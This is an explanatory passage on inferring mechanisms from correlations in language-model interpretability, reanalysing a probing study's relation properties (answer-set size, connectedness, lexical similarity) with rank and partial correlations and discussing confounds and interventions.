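# Inferring mechanisms from correlations in interpretability research: confounds, rival explanations and controlled interventions

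## Probes, factual relations and correlations: the background

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does using the numbers inside it. One of the most common tools for studying large language models is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is about someone's mother or the sport someone plays. Probes work very well for some kinds of fact and poorly for others, and these differences often correlate with measurable properties of the facts. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) found such a pattern across sixteen kinds of fact.

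Many different mechanisms inside a model would produce a pattern like this, and some possible explanations have little to do with the model at all. Choosing among them is a problem of causal inference, so it requires some ideas from that field as well as some basic facts about language models.

### Facts, and how a model recalls them

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject, the trumpet is the object, and "plays the instrument" is the relation, a type of link that many other facts share. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, stores facts in roughly this form and gives each relation an identifier, such as P25 for "mother" and P59 for "constellation". Anyone can therefore use it to calculate statistics such as a relation's answer-set size, which is the number of distinct objects the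 relation has.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given token and layer is a hidden state. Layers add to the vector and do not replace it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions through many heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and give it to a probe, as Popovič and Färber did.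 Many kinds of information share the stream, possibly in overlapping directions (superposition).

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model recalls a fact, based on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For example, a model should continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early and middle layers, the MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation and move it there too.

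Geva and colleagues got this result by disabling parts of the computation. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the rate of subject-related attributes in the subject's state by about 88%. The extraction step is less uniform, with attention visibly producing the answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries.

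Later work has kept the three-step outline but complicated its details. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) that in LLaMA 3.1 8B, the subject's state needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 on average. But for about 80% of facts, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job. The roles of attention and the MLPs also vary with the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations in Qwen-type models are located more in attention than in the MLPs. The three steps are therefore accurate enough for saying where a probe takes its input, but they don't describe the detailed mechanism of every model.

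### Training and scoring a probe

There are two functions in a probing experiment, as Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, sets it out. The original model *f* turns text into predictions and produces hidden states on the way. The probe *g* turns those hidden states into a guess about some property. The researcher trains *g* while leaving *f* alone. A linear probe computes one score for each relation *c* from the activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

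score of *c* = bias of *c* + (weight₁ × x₁) + (weight₂ × x₂) + …

Each relation has its own weights and bias. Training adjusts them on labelled examples until the correct relation tends to get the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences outside the training set.

Suppose the test has 200 sentences, of which 50 express "mother". The probe labels 60 sentences "mother" and is right about 30 of them. Its precision for "mother" is the share of sentences it labeled "mother" that express the relation, which is 30/60, or 50%. Its recall is the share of sentences expressing "mother" that it labeled correctly, which is 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

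Precision depends partly on which other relations are in the test. Suppose the 30 wrong cases all express "child" or "spouse". Removing those two relations from the test raises the precision for "mother" to 100%, without any change to the model or the probe.

A high score can mislead too, because a probe may memorise its training data, so that its score depends little on the hidden states. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and trained the same kind of probe on those. They defined selectivity as the score on the real labels minus the score on the random ones. Selectivity tended to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

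### Which relation, or which object?

Popovič and Färber's probe must identify the relation between a subject and an object from activations taken just before the model writes the object. For a sentence in which Jackie Shroff is the parent of Tiger Shroff, the correct output is "child", regardless of who the child is. Other researchers take the relation as given and try to decode the object. For example, they try to get "trumpet" from the hidden state for "Miles Davis" and the relation "plays the instrument".

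The main tool for decoding objects is the linear relational embedding, or LRE, which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied to language models. Call the subject's hidden state *s*. The model gets from *s* to its final output state by a complicated function *F*. For each relation, an LRE replaces *F* with a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

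F(s) ≈ LRE(s) = βWs + b

Hernandez and colleagues computed *W* from eight example facts. For each fact, they calculated the Jacobian of *F*, the matrix that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get *W*, and averaged the constant *b* over the same examples. The factor β is larger than 1 because *W* alone underestimated how far the output moves.

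Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top-ranked token matches the model's. An LRE that matches every answer, including the model's mistakes, is perfectly faithful. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of 47 relations. It also varies widely across relations in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured 87.5% for the capital of a country and 7.5% for the father of a person on OLMo-3-7B.

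Popovič and Färber's probes also did badly on family relations, but the two results may not share a cause, because answer-set size affects guessing the object and naming the relation differently. A large answer set almost automatically makes the object harder to guess. A guess is right about half the time if there are two possible answers, and almost never if the question is who a person's father was. Answer-set size has no such direct effect on naming the relation, because someone who guesses among sixteen equally common relations is right one time in sixteen, however many objects each relation has. A correlation between answer-set size and probe precision therefore needs some other explanation.

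### Rank correlation, confounders, mediators and interventions

Answer-set sizes in Wikidata run from under a hundred to more than a million, and in an ordinary correlation one giant relation could swamp the rest. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, avoids this by using only the order. Rank five relations from the smallest answer set to the largest, 1 to 5, and suppose their ranks for precision, from lowest to highest, are 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The differences between the paired ranks are 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4 (ignoring signs), and their squares add up to 38. With *n* relations and no ties,

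ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. A value of −1 would mean that the two orders are exact opposites, and 0 that there is no overall tendency either way.

A strong ρ can arise without either variable affecting the other. A confounder is a variable that influences both:

```
answer-set size  <--  topic of the relation  -->  probe precision
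```

Relations between people have large answer sets because there are many people. These relations may also appear in similar sentences (the same sentence can name a spouse and a child), which would make them hard for a probe to tell apart. Answer-set size and probe precision would then correlate even if size had no effect on precision.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect:

```
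subject's name  -->  MLP output at its last token  -->  object the model predicts
```

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) treats certain MLP layers as mediators of factual recall in this sense. The distinction between mediators and confounders matters in statistical analysis because holding a confounder fixed removes a spurious link, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The same correlations can fit both causal diagrams, so choosing between them requires information beyond the correlations.

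An intervention sets a variable by design. In the wording of *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026), it forces the variable to a value, "cutting its normal causal parents":

```
researcher's choice    -->  answer-set size  --?-->  probe precision
topic of the relation  ---------------------------->  probe precision
```

When the researcher sets the answer-set size directly, the topic no longer affects it. If precision still changes with the size, the topic cannot be the reason, provided that the researcher changed nothing else, which is usually hard to achieve.

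In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same prompt with 2020. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the name from one run into the other. In all four models they tested, this raised the score of the answer for the year the state came from, lowered the score of the answer for the year in the other prompt, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. Since the prompts differed only in the year, the copied state must have carried information that depended on the year, and later layers must have used it.

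### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to interpretability.

An association, expressed as P(y | x), lets an observer predict one variable from another. A probe's test score measures this kind of relationship. If the probe reliably identifies "mother", a researcher can conclude only that a linear classifier can decode the relation from these activations. The correlation between answer-set size and precision is a separate association because its data points are whole relations, while the probe's data points are sentences.

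An intervention sets *x* to see what happens to *y*, which Pearl writes P(y | do(x)). A probe score does not measure this effect, but a probe can suggest what to alter. Such interventions have had mixed results, so whether a model uses a decodable property has to be tested case by case. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's hidden states and got better predictions on examples that test subject–verb agreement, which is evidence that the model used what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could decode, such as parts of speech, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large loss in the model's own performance.

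Counterfactual questions are about a single case that has already happened. For example, if a model answered a prompt wrongly, would it have answered correctly had one activation been different? The probability of outcome *y* under *x*, given that *x′* and *y′* in fact occurred, is written P(y_x | x′, y′). Estimating it requires assumptions about what else stays fixed. Neither a probe score alone nor an average effect over a thousand prompts is enough to establish what would have happened on a single prompt.

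Collecting more observational data is not enough to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that observations do not determine the answers to these questions for almost all causal models, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. Answering them requires either an intervention or assumptions strong enough to replace it.

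### What counts as a mechanism

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) follows the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Adding the philosopher James Woodward's view that causal claims are about what happens under interventions helps make this definition testable. Anyone who proposes a mechanism then has to name its parts and operations and predict how altering them would change the outcome.

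Geva and colleagues' account of recall meets this standard fairly well. It includes parts (the early MLPs), an operation (adding attributes to the subject's state) and the result of switching those parts off. The claim "The model finds family relations difficult" meets it poorly because it includes no part that a researcher could alter.

Redundancy makes the test harder to interpret. If a model has a second path to the same fact, disabling the first may leave the answer intact even though the first alone produced it in the normal run. A prediction about an intervention's effect therefore has to account for backup paths. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether models use the deeper paths at all when no one intervenes.

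Probe precision depends on the probe, its training sentences and the other relations in the test, as well as on the language model. Popovič and Färber warn that their attribution scores explain the probe's decision, not the computation inside the model. "Mother" might score low because of the sentences, which would be a valid mechanism, but one outside the language model.

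## The starting case: relation properties that track probe precision

"Mother" is one of sixteen relations in the study that Popovič and Färber released in April 2026 and published that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference. They investigated which of a model's activations let a linear probe identify a relation, and which properties of a relation predict whether the probe will succeed. Their results on relation properties are correlations, and what these mean depends on their choice of sentences, prompt and probe.

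### The sentences and the prompt

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2018) collected the sentences in *FewRel* by matching Wikipedia against Wikidata. A sentence became a candidate example of a relation if it mentioned two entities that Wikidata links by that relation. This matching makes mistakes because a sentence can mention an actress and her son only as members of the same cast, so at least two annotators judged whether a reader could deduce the relation from each sentence. Han and colleagues also allowed only one sentence per pair of entities for each relation, so that a classifier could not do well by memorising pairs.

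The finished dataset, FewRel, has 100 relations with 700 sentences each. Popovič and Färber used the 16 relations in its validation portion. Since every relation has the same number of sentences, a shortage of examples cannot explain why the probe does worse on some relations than on others.

The sentences follow no fixed template, which creates a problem for a model that processes text from left to right. In "Anna raised Ben, her only son", the clearest sign of the relation comes after the object. Just before "Ben", the model has not yet processed those words. Popovič and Färber solved this with a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. The model first receives the whole sentence with both names blanked out, along with an instruction to complete it. The answer then begins, with the first name in place, and stops just before the second:

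```
wife of Bollywood actor, Jackie Shroff and mother of | Tiger Shroff

^

probe position
```

The probe takes its input at the marked position, after the model has processed everything in the sentence except the object's name. The correct label here is "child", although the sentence contains "wife" and "mother" but not "child". The probe's score does not depend on whether the model would have written "Tiger Shroff" next.

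### The input to the probe

The probe's input consists of the separate contributions that the attention heads make to the residual stream at the probe position. For head *h* at position *t*, the contribution is

Δ(h, t) = W_O,h × Σ_j [ Attn_h(t, j) × V_h(j) ]

The sum runs over every token *j* up to *t*. V_h(j) is the value vector the head computes from the hidden state at token *j*, and Attn_h(t, j) is the head's attention weight on that token. The matrix W_O,h converts the weighted sum into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream.

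LLaMA-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and each contributes a vector of 4,096 numbers, so there are about 4.2 million candidate inputs. The researchers kept up to 3,000 per relation. To choose them, they ranked the training sentences by each candidate's value and scored the candidate by how high the relation's sentences ranked. A candidate gets a perfect score if all of those sentences rank above all the others. They then trained a linear probe on the selected inputs.

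They ran this procedure on four models fine-tuned to follow instructions: LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. In the easy setting, each test (an "episode") used five relations with five training sentences each, and the subject came first in every sentence. They trained a new probe for each episode and averaged the results over 500 episodes for each of five random seeds, so the results describe a way of making probes more than any single probe.

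Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The per-head contributions gave between 89.66% and 91.09%, with the best result on LLaMA-3.1 8B. On that model, the full attention state, without the split by head, gave 86.79%. Using only the part of each head's contribution that came from the last token of the first name gave 64.59%. Much of the information about the relation must therefore come from other words, as one would expect from Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

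Accuracy also depends on how the researchers built the probe. With one training sentence per relation instead of five, the per-head contributions on LLaMA-3.1 8B gave only 42.75%, compared with 58.93% from the full attention state. The selection step is a likely reason. When only one of five sentences belongs to the relation, a candidate that carries no information about the relation will still rank that sentence first one time in five. Around 840,000 of the 4.2 million candidates could therefore get a perfect score by chance, and only 3,000 candidates are selected.

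### From five relations to sixteen

In the hard setting, the probe had to choose among all sixteen relations, again with five training sentences per relation. Popovič and Färber also included sentences that mention the object before the subject. If both were blanked out in these sentences, the model would fill in the subject at the probe position, and the relation from the first name to the second would be reversed ("child of" instead of "parent of"). They therefore blanked out only the object, so that the model still had to supply it, with the rest of the text available.

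The average F1 score across relations was 66.81% for Qwen3 4B, 68.03% for LLaMA-3.2 1B, 70.01% for LLaMA-3.2 3B and 72.13% for LLaMA-3.1 8B. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The larger number of relations probably caused much of the drop from the easy setting, since accuracy on LLaMA-3.1 8B had already fallen to 84.71% when there were ten relations and the subject still came first. The change in the sentences and prompts may have caused some of the rest.

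Individual relations varied widely around these averages. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, F1 ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for "constellation". The table below gives each relation's precision on this model and the three properties that Popovič and Färber compared with it. Lexical similarity is in thousandths, so 31.8 means 0.0318.

| Relation | Answer-set size | Connectedness | Lexical similarity (thousandths) | Probe precision (%) |
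|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| constellation | 88 | 1.000 | 31.8 | 98.81 |
| competition class | 1,298 | 1.005 | 24.6 | 97.82 |
| voice type | 96 | 1.007 | 28.3 | 94.19 |
| original language of film or TV show | 783 | 1.001 | 49.8 | 90.01 |
| crosses | 15,572 | 1.085 | 48.4 | 87.93 |
| position played on team / speciality | 408 | 1.005 | 30.0 | 85.59 |
| military, police or special rank | 1,908 | 1.001 | 28.7 | 77.15 |
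| sport | 2,170 | 1.001 | 6.9 | 76.22 |
| in or beside a body of water | 23,979 | 1.096 | 0.0 | 75.54 |
| main subject | 524,961 | 1.991 | 0.0 | 69.62 |
| member of | 79,764 | 1.097 | 0.0 | 68.75 |
| follows | 1,706,612 | 1.935 | 0.0 | 65.88 |
| child | 1,216,423 | 1.998 | 0.0 | 47.27 |
| mother | 371,609 | 2.000 | 0.0 | 43.89 |
| part of | 576,931 | 1.660 | 0.0 | 40.47 |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.030 | 0.0 | 40.09 |

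The pattern is similar on the other models. Across all four, precision was between 37% and 40% for "spouse" and above 98% for "constellation". Within the LLaMA family, precision for "spouse" was only about two points higher at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. The similarity across models is weaker evidence about what does explain it, because all four received the same sentences.

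### Measuring the three properties

Popovič and Färber counted answer-set size, which they call output range, across all of Wikidata. Precision tends to fall as output range rises, with some exceptions. For example, the relation "follows" has the largest output range, but its precision is about 26 points higher than that of "spouse".

To measure each relation's connectedness, the researchers sampled 1,000 distinct subject–object pairs and took the mean number of direct "truthy" Wikidata properties linking the two entities in a pair. The minimum is 1, since every sampled pair has at least the relation that put it in the sample. Wikidata editors can rank competing statements about the same thing, and the documentation for Wikimedia's *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder*, part of the software behind Wikidata, defines truthy statements as those with the best rank that is not "deprecated". Higher connectedness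 correlates with lower precision.

Several relations have values close to 2, and for the family relations the reason seems to be that Wikidata is meant to store these facts in both directions. Every "mother" statement should have a matching "child" statement, an example used in a TU Dresden course exercise on inverse constraints. Wikidata also treats "spouse" as its own inverse, although *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) reports more than 3,800 one-way spouse statements as of June 2020. If the count covers both directions, an ordinary mother and child will have two links even if nothing else connects them. The mean for "spouse" is 2.030, so some couples must have at least three links.

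Lexical similarity is calculated from the FewRel sentences, not from Wikidata. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word in a sentence a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that sentence and lower if it occurs in many other sentences. The cosine similarity between two sentences is 0 when they share no weighted words and 1 when their word weights are in the same proportions. Popovič and Färber took the median over pairs of sentences for the same relation. A median of 0 means that at least half of the pairs shared no weighted words, which is plausible for sentences that average 25 tokens if the calculation leaves out very common words such as "the".

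Higher lexical similarity correlates with higher precision. The eight relations with the lowest precision all have a median lexical similarity of 0. Popovič and Färber included this measure to check for a possible confounder, because a probe might do well on a relation simply by picking up words that recur in its sentences.

### How many heads carry the signal

The fourth correlate comes from the probe's own weights. Popovič and Färber introduced a measure called HeadScore, which is the net amount that one attention head contributes to the probe's decision. It compares the relation the probe chose with the relations it rejected:

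HeadScore of a head = Σ_m (w_m − r_m) × x_m

Here x_m is one of the probe's inputs from that head, and w_m is its weight for the chosen relation. r_m is an average of its weights for the other fifteen relations, with those that came closest to winning counting most. Suppose a head supplies two inputs, 3 and 1, with weights of 2 and 0.5 for the chosen relation and average weights of 0 and 1.5 for the others. Its HeadScore is (2 − 0) × 3 + (0.5 − 1.5) × 1 = 5. A positive score favours the chosen relation, and a negative score counts against it.

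The researchers then ranked the heads by absolute score and counted how many they needed to reach 95% of the total. If five heads score 6, −3, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, for example, their absolute scores add up to 10. The top two heads account for 90% and the top three for 96%, so the count is three. Relations with a lower count, whose signal is concentrated in fewer heads, tend to have higher precision.

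Researchers can compute the other three properties from Wikidata and the FewRel sentences before choosing a language model, but they can count the heads only after training a probe. Training another probe on a different five sentences per relation, or selecting more inputs for it, could change the count even if the relation, the text and the language model stayed the same. A low count also doesn't show that the model uses few heads for the relation, because other heads may carry the same information but have little weight in the probe or be left out of its inputs.

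For the same reason, the head count is not a fourth possible cause alongside the three properties. The same training procedure produces both precision and the head count, and whatever makes a relation easy to separate could raise precision and lower the head count. Popovič and Färber suggest using the head count as a "data-free diagnostic" of how a probe will behave when labelled test data are scarce. "Label-free" might be more accurate, because HeadScore uses the relation the probe chose and so needs no correct answers, but it still needs activations from running sentences through the model.

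### The explanations Popovič and Färber offer

Popovič and Färber begin with answer-set size. A relation with many possible objects may be more generic and so harder for the language model to recognise in a sentence. The probe would then do badly because the model's activations contain no clear signal. "Part of" fits this explanation well, since it can link a chapter to a book or a battle to a war. "Mother" fits less well, because its meaning is very specific and its answer set is large only because different people have different mothers. Popovič and Färber call answer-set size a coarse proxy for how specific a relation is.

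Their explanation for connectedness is that when two entities have several relations to each other, the model may represent more than one of them at the probe position, in overlapping directions (superposition). A linear probe would have trouble telling these relations apart, because activity along one direction would also raise the scores of relations whose directions overlap with it. The model could still go on to produce the right object. On this account, the model handles the relation well and the low precision comes from reading its activations with a linear classifier, whereas on the account based on generic relations, the model also handles the relation poorly.

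The correlation with lexical similarity suggests that recurring words may explain part of the pattern. Sentences about constellations presumably often mention stars, and the probe, the model or both could rely on such words. Popovič and Färber tested this by tracing the probe's decisions back to individual tokens, and concluded that these words may contribute but are probably not the main cause.

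They write that their analysis "cannot disentangle" these explanations, and that doing so will take "controlled interventions and more tightly designed experiments". The table shows why. "Child", "mother", "spouse", "follows" and "main subject" all have very large answer sets, pairs with about two links, and sentences that share little vocabulary, so all three explanations predict low precision for them. "Constellation" and "voice type" have the opposite properties, so all three predict high precision. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence about which they make different predictions.

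## Check what sixteen relations and three proxies can show

Before looking for new evidence, a researcher should check how much the existing table can support. Popovič and Färber published the figures for every relation, so anyone can redo the statistics. The correlations, intervals and ratios below are new calculations from their table for LLaMA-3.1 8B, except where another model or study is named.

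### Recomputing the correlations

Spearman's ρ needs only the ranks. Here rank 1 means the smallest answer set or the lowest precision.

| Relation | Rank by answer-set size | Rank by precision | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| constellation | 1 | 16 | −15 | 225 |
| voice type | 2 | 14 | −12 | 144 |
| position played on team / speciality | 3 | 11 | −8 | 64 |
| original language of film or TV show | 4 | 13 | −9 | 81 |
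| competition class | 5 | 15 | −10 | 100 |
| military, police or special rank | 6 | 10 | −4 | 16 |
| sport | 7 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| crosses | 8 | 12 | −4 | 16 |
| in or beside a body of water | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| member of | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| mother | 11 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| main subject | 12 | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| part of | 13 | 2 | 11 | 121 |
| spouse | 14 | 1 | 13 | 169 |
| child | 15 | 4 | 11 | 121 |
| follows | 16 | 5 | 11 | 121 |

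The last column adds up to 1,288, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,288) / (16 × 255) = 1 − 7,728 / 4,080 = −0.89

The other two properties have ties, so tied relations get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The full set of correlations is:

| | Answer-set size | Connectedness | Lexical similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe precision | −0.89 | −0.84 | +0.84 |
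| Answer-set size | | +0.85 | −0.82 |
| Connectedness | | | −0.81 |

The top row confirms the pattern that Popovič and Färber describe. It is also unlikely to be a fluke of small numbers. An approximate 95% interval for the −0.89 runs from −0.96 to −0.72, and using recall instead of precision gives −0.82. (The intervals here use Fisher's transformation, which treats ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) as normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With ranks and so few relations, they are probably slightly too narrow.)

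In the lower rows, the three properties correlate with each other almost as strongly as they do with precision, so any one of them could correlate with precision only because it correlates with another.

### Holding one property fixed

A partial correlation is the usual first attempt to separate such variables. It measures how closely two variables go together after subtracting from each the part that a third variable predicts. For connectedness (c) and precision (p), with answer-set size (s) held fixed, the formula is

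r(c,p | s) = [r(c,p) − r(c,s) × r(s,p)] / √[(1 − r(c,s)²) × (1 − r(s,p)²)]

With the values from the table, the numerator is −0.841 + 0.853 × 0.894, or about −0.079. The denominator is √(0.272 × 0.201), or about 0.234, so the result is −0.34. The same method gives the other rows below. Each extra variable held fixed reduces the effective number of relations by one.

| Property compared with precision | Held fixed | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
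|---|---|---:|---:|
| Connectedness | Answer-set size | −0.34 | −0.72 to 0.21 |
| Answer-set size | Connectedness | −0.63 | −0.86 to −0.17 |
| Lexical similarity | Answer-set size | +0.39 | −0.15 to 0.75 |
| Answer-set size | Lexical similarity | −0.66 | −0.88 to −0.23 |
| Answer-set size | Both of the others | −0.53 | −0.83 to 0.00 |

The interval for answer-set size excludes zero when either of the other two properties is held fixed, while their intervals include zero when answer-set size is held fixed. But the interval for connectedness also includes −0.63, the estimate for answer-set size, so the data are consistent with connectedness mattering just as much. When both of the other properties are held fixed, the interval for answer-set size reaches zero too.

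The intervals are wide because the properties are collinear, meaning that each is largely predictable from the others. In a regression that predicts precision from two properties, the correlation *r* between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

For answer-set size and connectedness, *r* is 0.853 and the variance inflation factor is 3.7. The variance of an estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of relations, so a study would need about 59 relations to estimate the separate effects as precisely as 16 would allow if the two properties were uncorrelated. Adding lexical similarity to the regression raises the factor for answer-set size to 4.5 and the number of relations needed to 72.

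These numbers depend on the new relations repeating the pattern of the old ones. A relation that breaks the pattern, such as one with a huge answer set whose pairs have only one link, would be much more informative than another relation like "constellation".

### Looking within groups

Another way to hold connectedness roughly fixed is to stratify, or split the relations into groups with similar connectedness and compute the correlation inside each group. In the table, ten relations have a connectedness below 1.1 and the other six are at 1.66 or above, so the gap between them is an obvious place to split.

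In the first group, answer-set size still correlates with precision at −0.82, with an interval from −0.96 to −0.39. In the second group, which has six relations, the correlation is +0.09, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.84. That interval includes strong correlations in both directions, so it can't show whether answer-set size matters only up to some ceiling, as the difference between the groups might suggest.

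The −0.82 correlation is better evidence, though other properties still vary within that group. Its three relations with the largest answer sets ("crosses", "in or beside a body of water" and "member of") also have the highest connectedness, and the last two have a lexical similarity of zero. Across the ten relations, answer-set size and lexical similarity correlate at −0.56. So the comparison mostly rules out connectedness as an explanation within this group, but it doesn't rule out wording.

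Counting the relations in each combination shows a more basic difficulty:

| | Answer set below 80,000 | Answer set above 370,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connectedness below 1.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Connectedness above 1.6 | 0 | 6 |

The explanations would predict different results in the two empty cells. If large answer sets cause low precision, relations in the top right cell should do badly, but if multiple links cause it, they should do well. A regression will still produce separate estimates for the two properties, but partly by extrapolating from small differences within the full cells, assuming the same trend continues into the empty ones.

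### Why more sentences or models don't help

For a claim about properties of relations, the unit of analysis is the relation, so the sample size is sixteen, even though the relations have 11,200 sentences between them. Every sentence about "mother" has the same answer-set size, 371,609. Adding more of these sentences gives a more exact estimate of the precision for "mother" but doesn't add another answer-set size to compare it with.

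Psycholinguists have dealt with a version of this mistake for decades. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treated the chosen words as if they were the only ones of interest. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with the example of a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 56 meals. If only seven cats ate those meals, the company has much less evidence about cats in general than it would from 56 different cats, because all of one cat's meals reflect the same tastes.

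Each cat tried both recipes, so the company can compare the recipes within a cat and cancel out its general appetite. The probing data don't allow a comparison like this within a relation, because each relation has only one answer-set size.

The four language models also don't provide four independent confirmations. The correlation between answer-set size and precision is −0.82 for LLaMA-3.2 1B, −0.88 for LLaMA-3.2 3B, −0.89 for LLaMA-3.1 8B and −0.76 for Qwen3 4B. Popovič and Färber tested every model on the same relations and dataset, and the three property columns are identical in all four tables. The models also rank the relations in nearly the same order. The precision ranks for LLaMA-3.1 8B correlate with those for the other three models at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.90.

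If "constellation" is easy because its sentences mention stars, it will be easy for all four models and will strengthen the correlation in each. Stacking the tables into 64 rows and treating the rows as independent would narrow the interval around −0.89 from (−0.96, −0.72) to about (−0.93, −0.83) without adding any relations. A fifth model would provide more evidence about whether the correlation holds across models, but testing whether it holds beyond these sixteen relations requires more relations.

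### What the connectedness count measures

Each of the three properties is a proxy for something harder to measure. The explanations are about what the proxies stand for, and the calculations so far do not account for the difference.

Connectedness is supposed to measure how many different relations hold between two entities, but its values bunch near 1 and near 2, with only "part of" (1.660) clearly in between. One would expect a wider spread if some pairs shared one relation and others three or four. As the family relations suggest, a second link may just be the first fact stored in the opposite direction.

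Two of the other high values fit this account. Wikidata's page *part of (P361)* describes the property as the inverse of "has part". CityGraph's pages *follows (P155)* and *followed by (P156)* reproduce Wikidata's definitions of another inverse pair, where one property points to the previous item in a series and the other to the next. If the album *B* follows the album *A*, then *A* is followed by *B*, so Wikidata can hold two links for one fact. On this account, the 1.660 for "part of" would mean that many pairs lack the matching "has part" statement.

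"Main subject" is the exception. Its connectedness is 1.991, but the description in Wikidata's *main subject (P921)* mentions no inverse. It points editors to a related property, "depicts", so a painting could be linked to its sitter by both properties. This seems unlikely to account for nearly every pair in a sample of 1,000, so the second link remains unexplained.

The account also holds only if the count includes links in both directions, which Popovič and Färber's definition doesn't specify. A mean of exactly 2.000 for "mother" would be hard to explain otherwise. Repeating the count on Wikidata, with the direction and name of each link recorded and mirrored links left out, would settle the question. If the high values then drop to about 1, connectedness mostly reflects whether Wikidata stores a relation in both directions.

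This would weaken the explanation based on superposition but not refute it. That explanation holds only if the model represents several relations between the same two entities at the probe position, and a mirrored statement in a database is poor evidence that it does. The model's activations might still represent several relations for pairs in a family, and a better count could show this. Even the current numbers leave a lot unexplained, since "main subject" and "spouse" have almost the same connectedness but differ in precision by nearly 30 points.

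### What the other two proxies measure

Lexical similarity is 0.0 for all eight relations with the lowest precision, so it can't explain why their precision ranges from 40.09% for "spouse" to 75.54% for "in or beside a body of water". These eight relations also have the largest answer sets.

Among the other eight relations, where lexical similarity varies, its correlation with precision is only 0.24. Most of the +0.84 in the full table therefore comes from the gap between the two groups of eight. The interval for these eight is wide (−0.56 to 0.81), so similarity and precision could still be related within the group. Using the mean similarity, or the share of sentence pairs with any weighted word in common, would give fewer zeros.

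Even a finer version of the same measure would compare sentences only within a relation, whereas a classifier benefits from words that are common in one relation and rare in the rest. Suppose every "mother" sentence contained "son" or "daughter", and "child" sentences contained those words just as often. The "mother" sentences would be similar to each other, but the words would do little to help a classifier distinguish the two relations. A better proxy would subtract the similarity *between* relations from the similarity within them.

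Popovič and Färber use answer-set size as a proxy for how specific a relation is, but the two don't match for relations like "mother". Answer-set size is also a count of what editors have entered in Wikidata, so importing a large genealogy would increase it without changing the meaning of "mother" or the language model. Moderate changes like this would have little effect on the correlation, because ρ uses only the order. The mismatch with specificity is more serious, and collecting more data won't fix it.

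### Labels that compete with each other

The outcome also needs checking. "Mother", "child" and "spouse" are alternative labels in the same test, so the probe might reliably detect family sentences but fail to distinguish between the relations they express.

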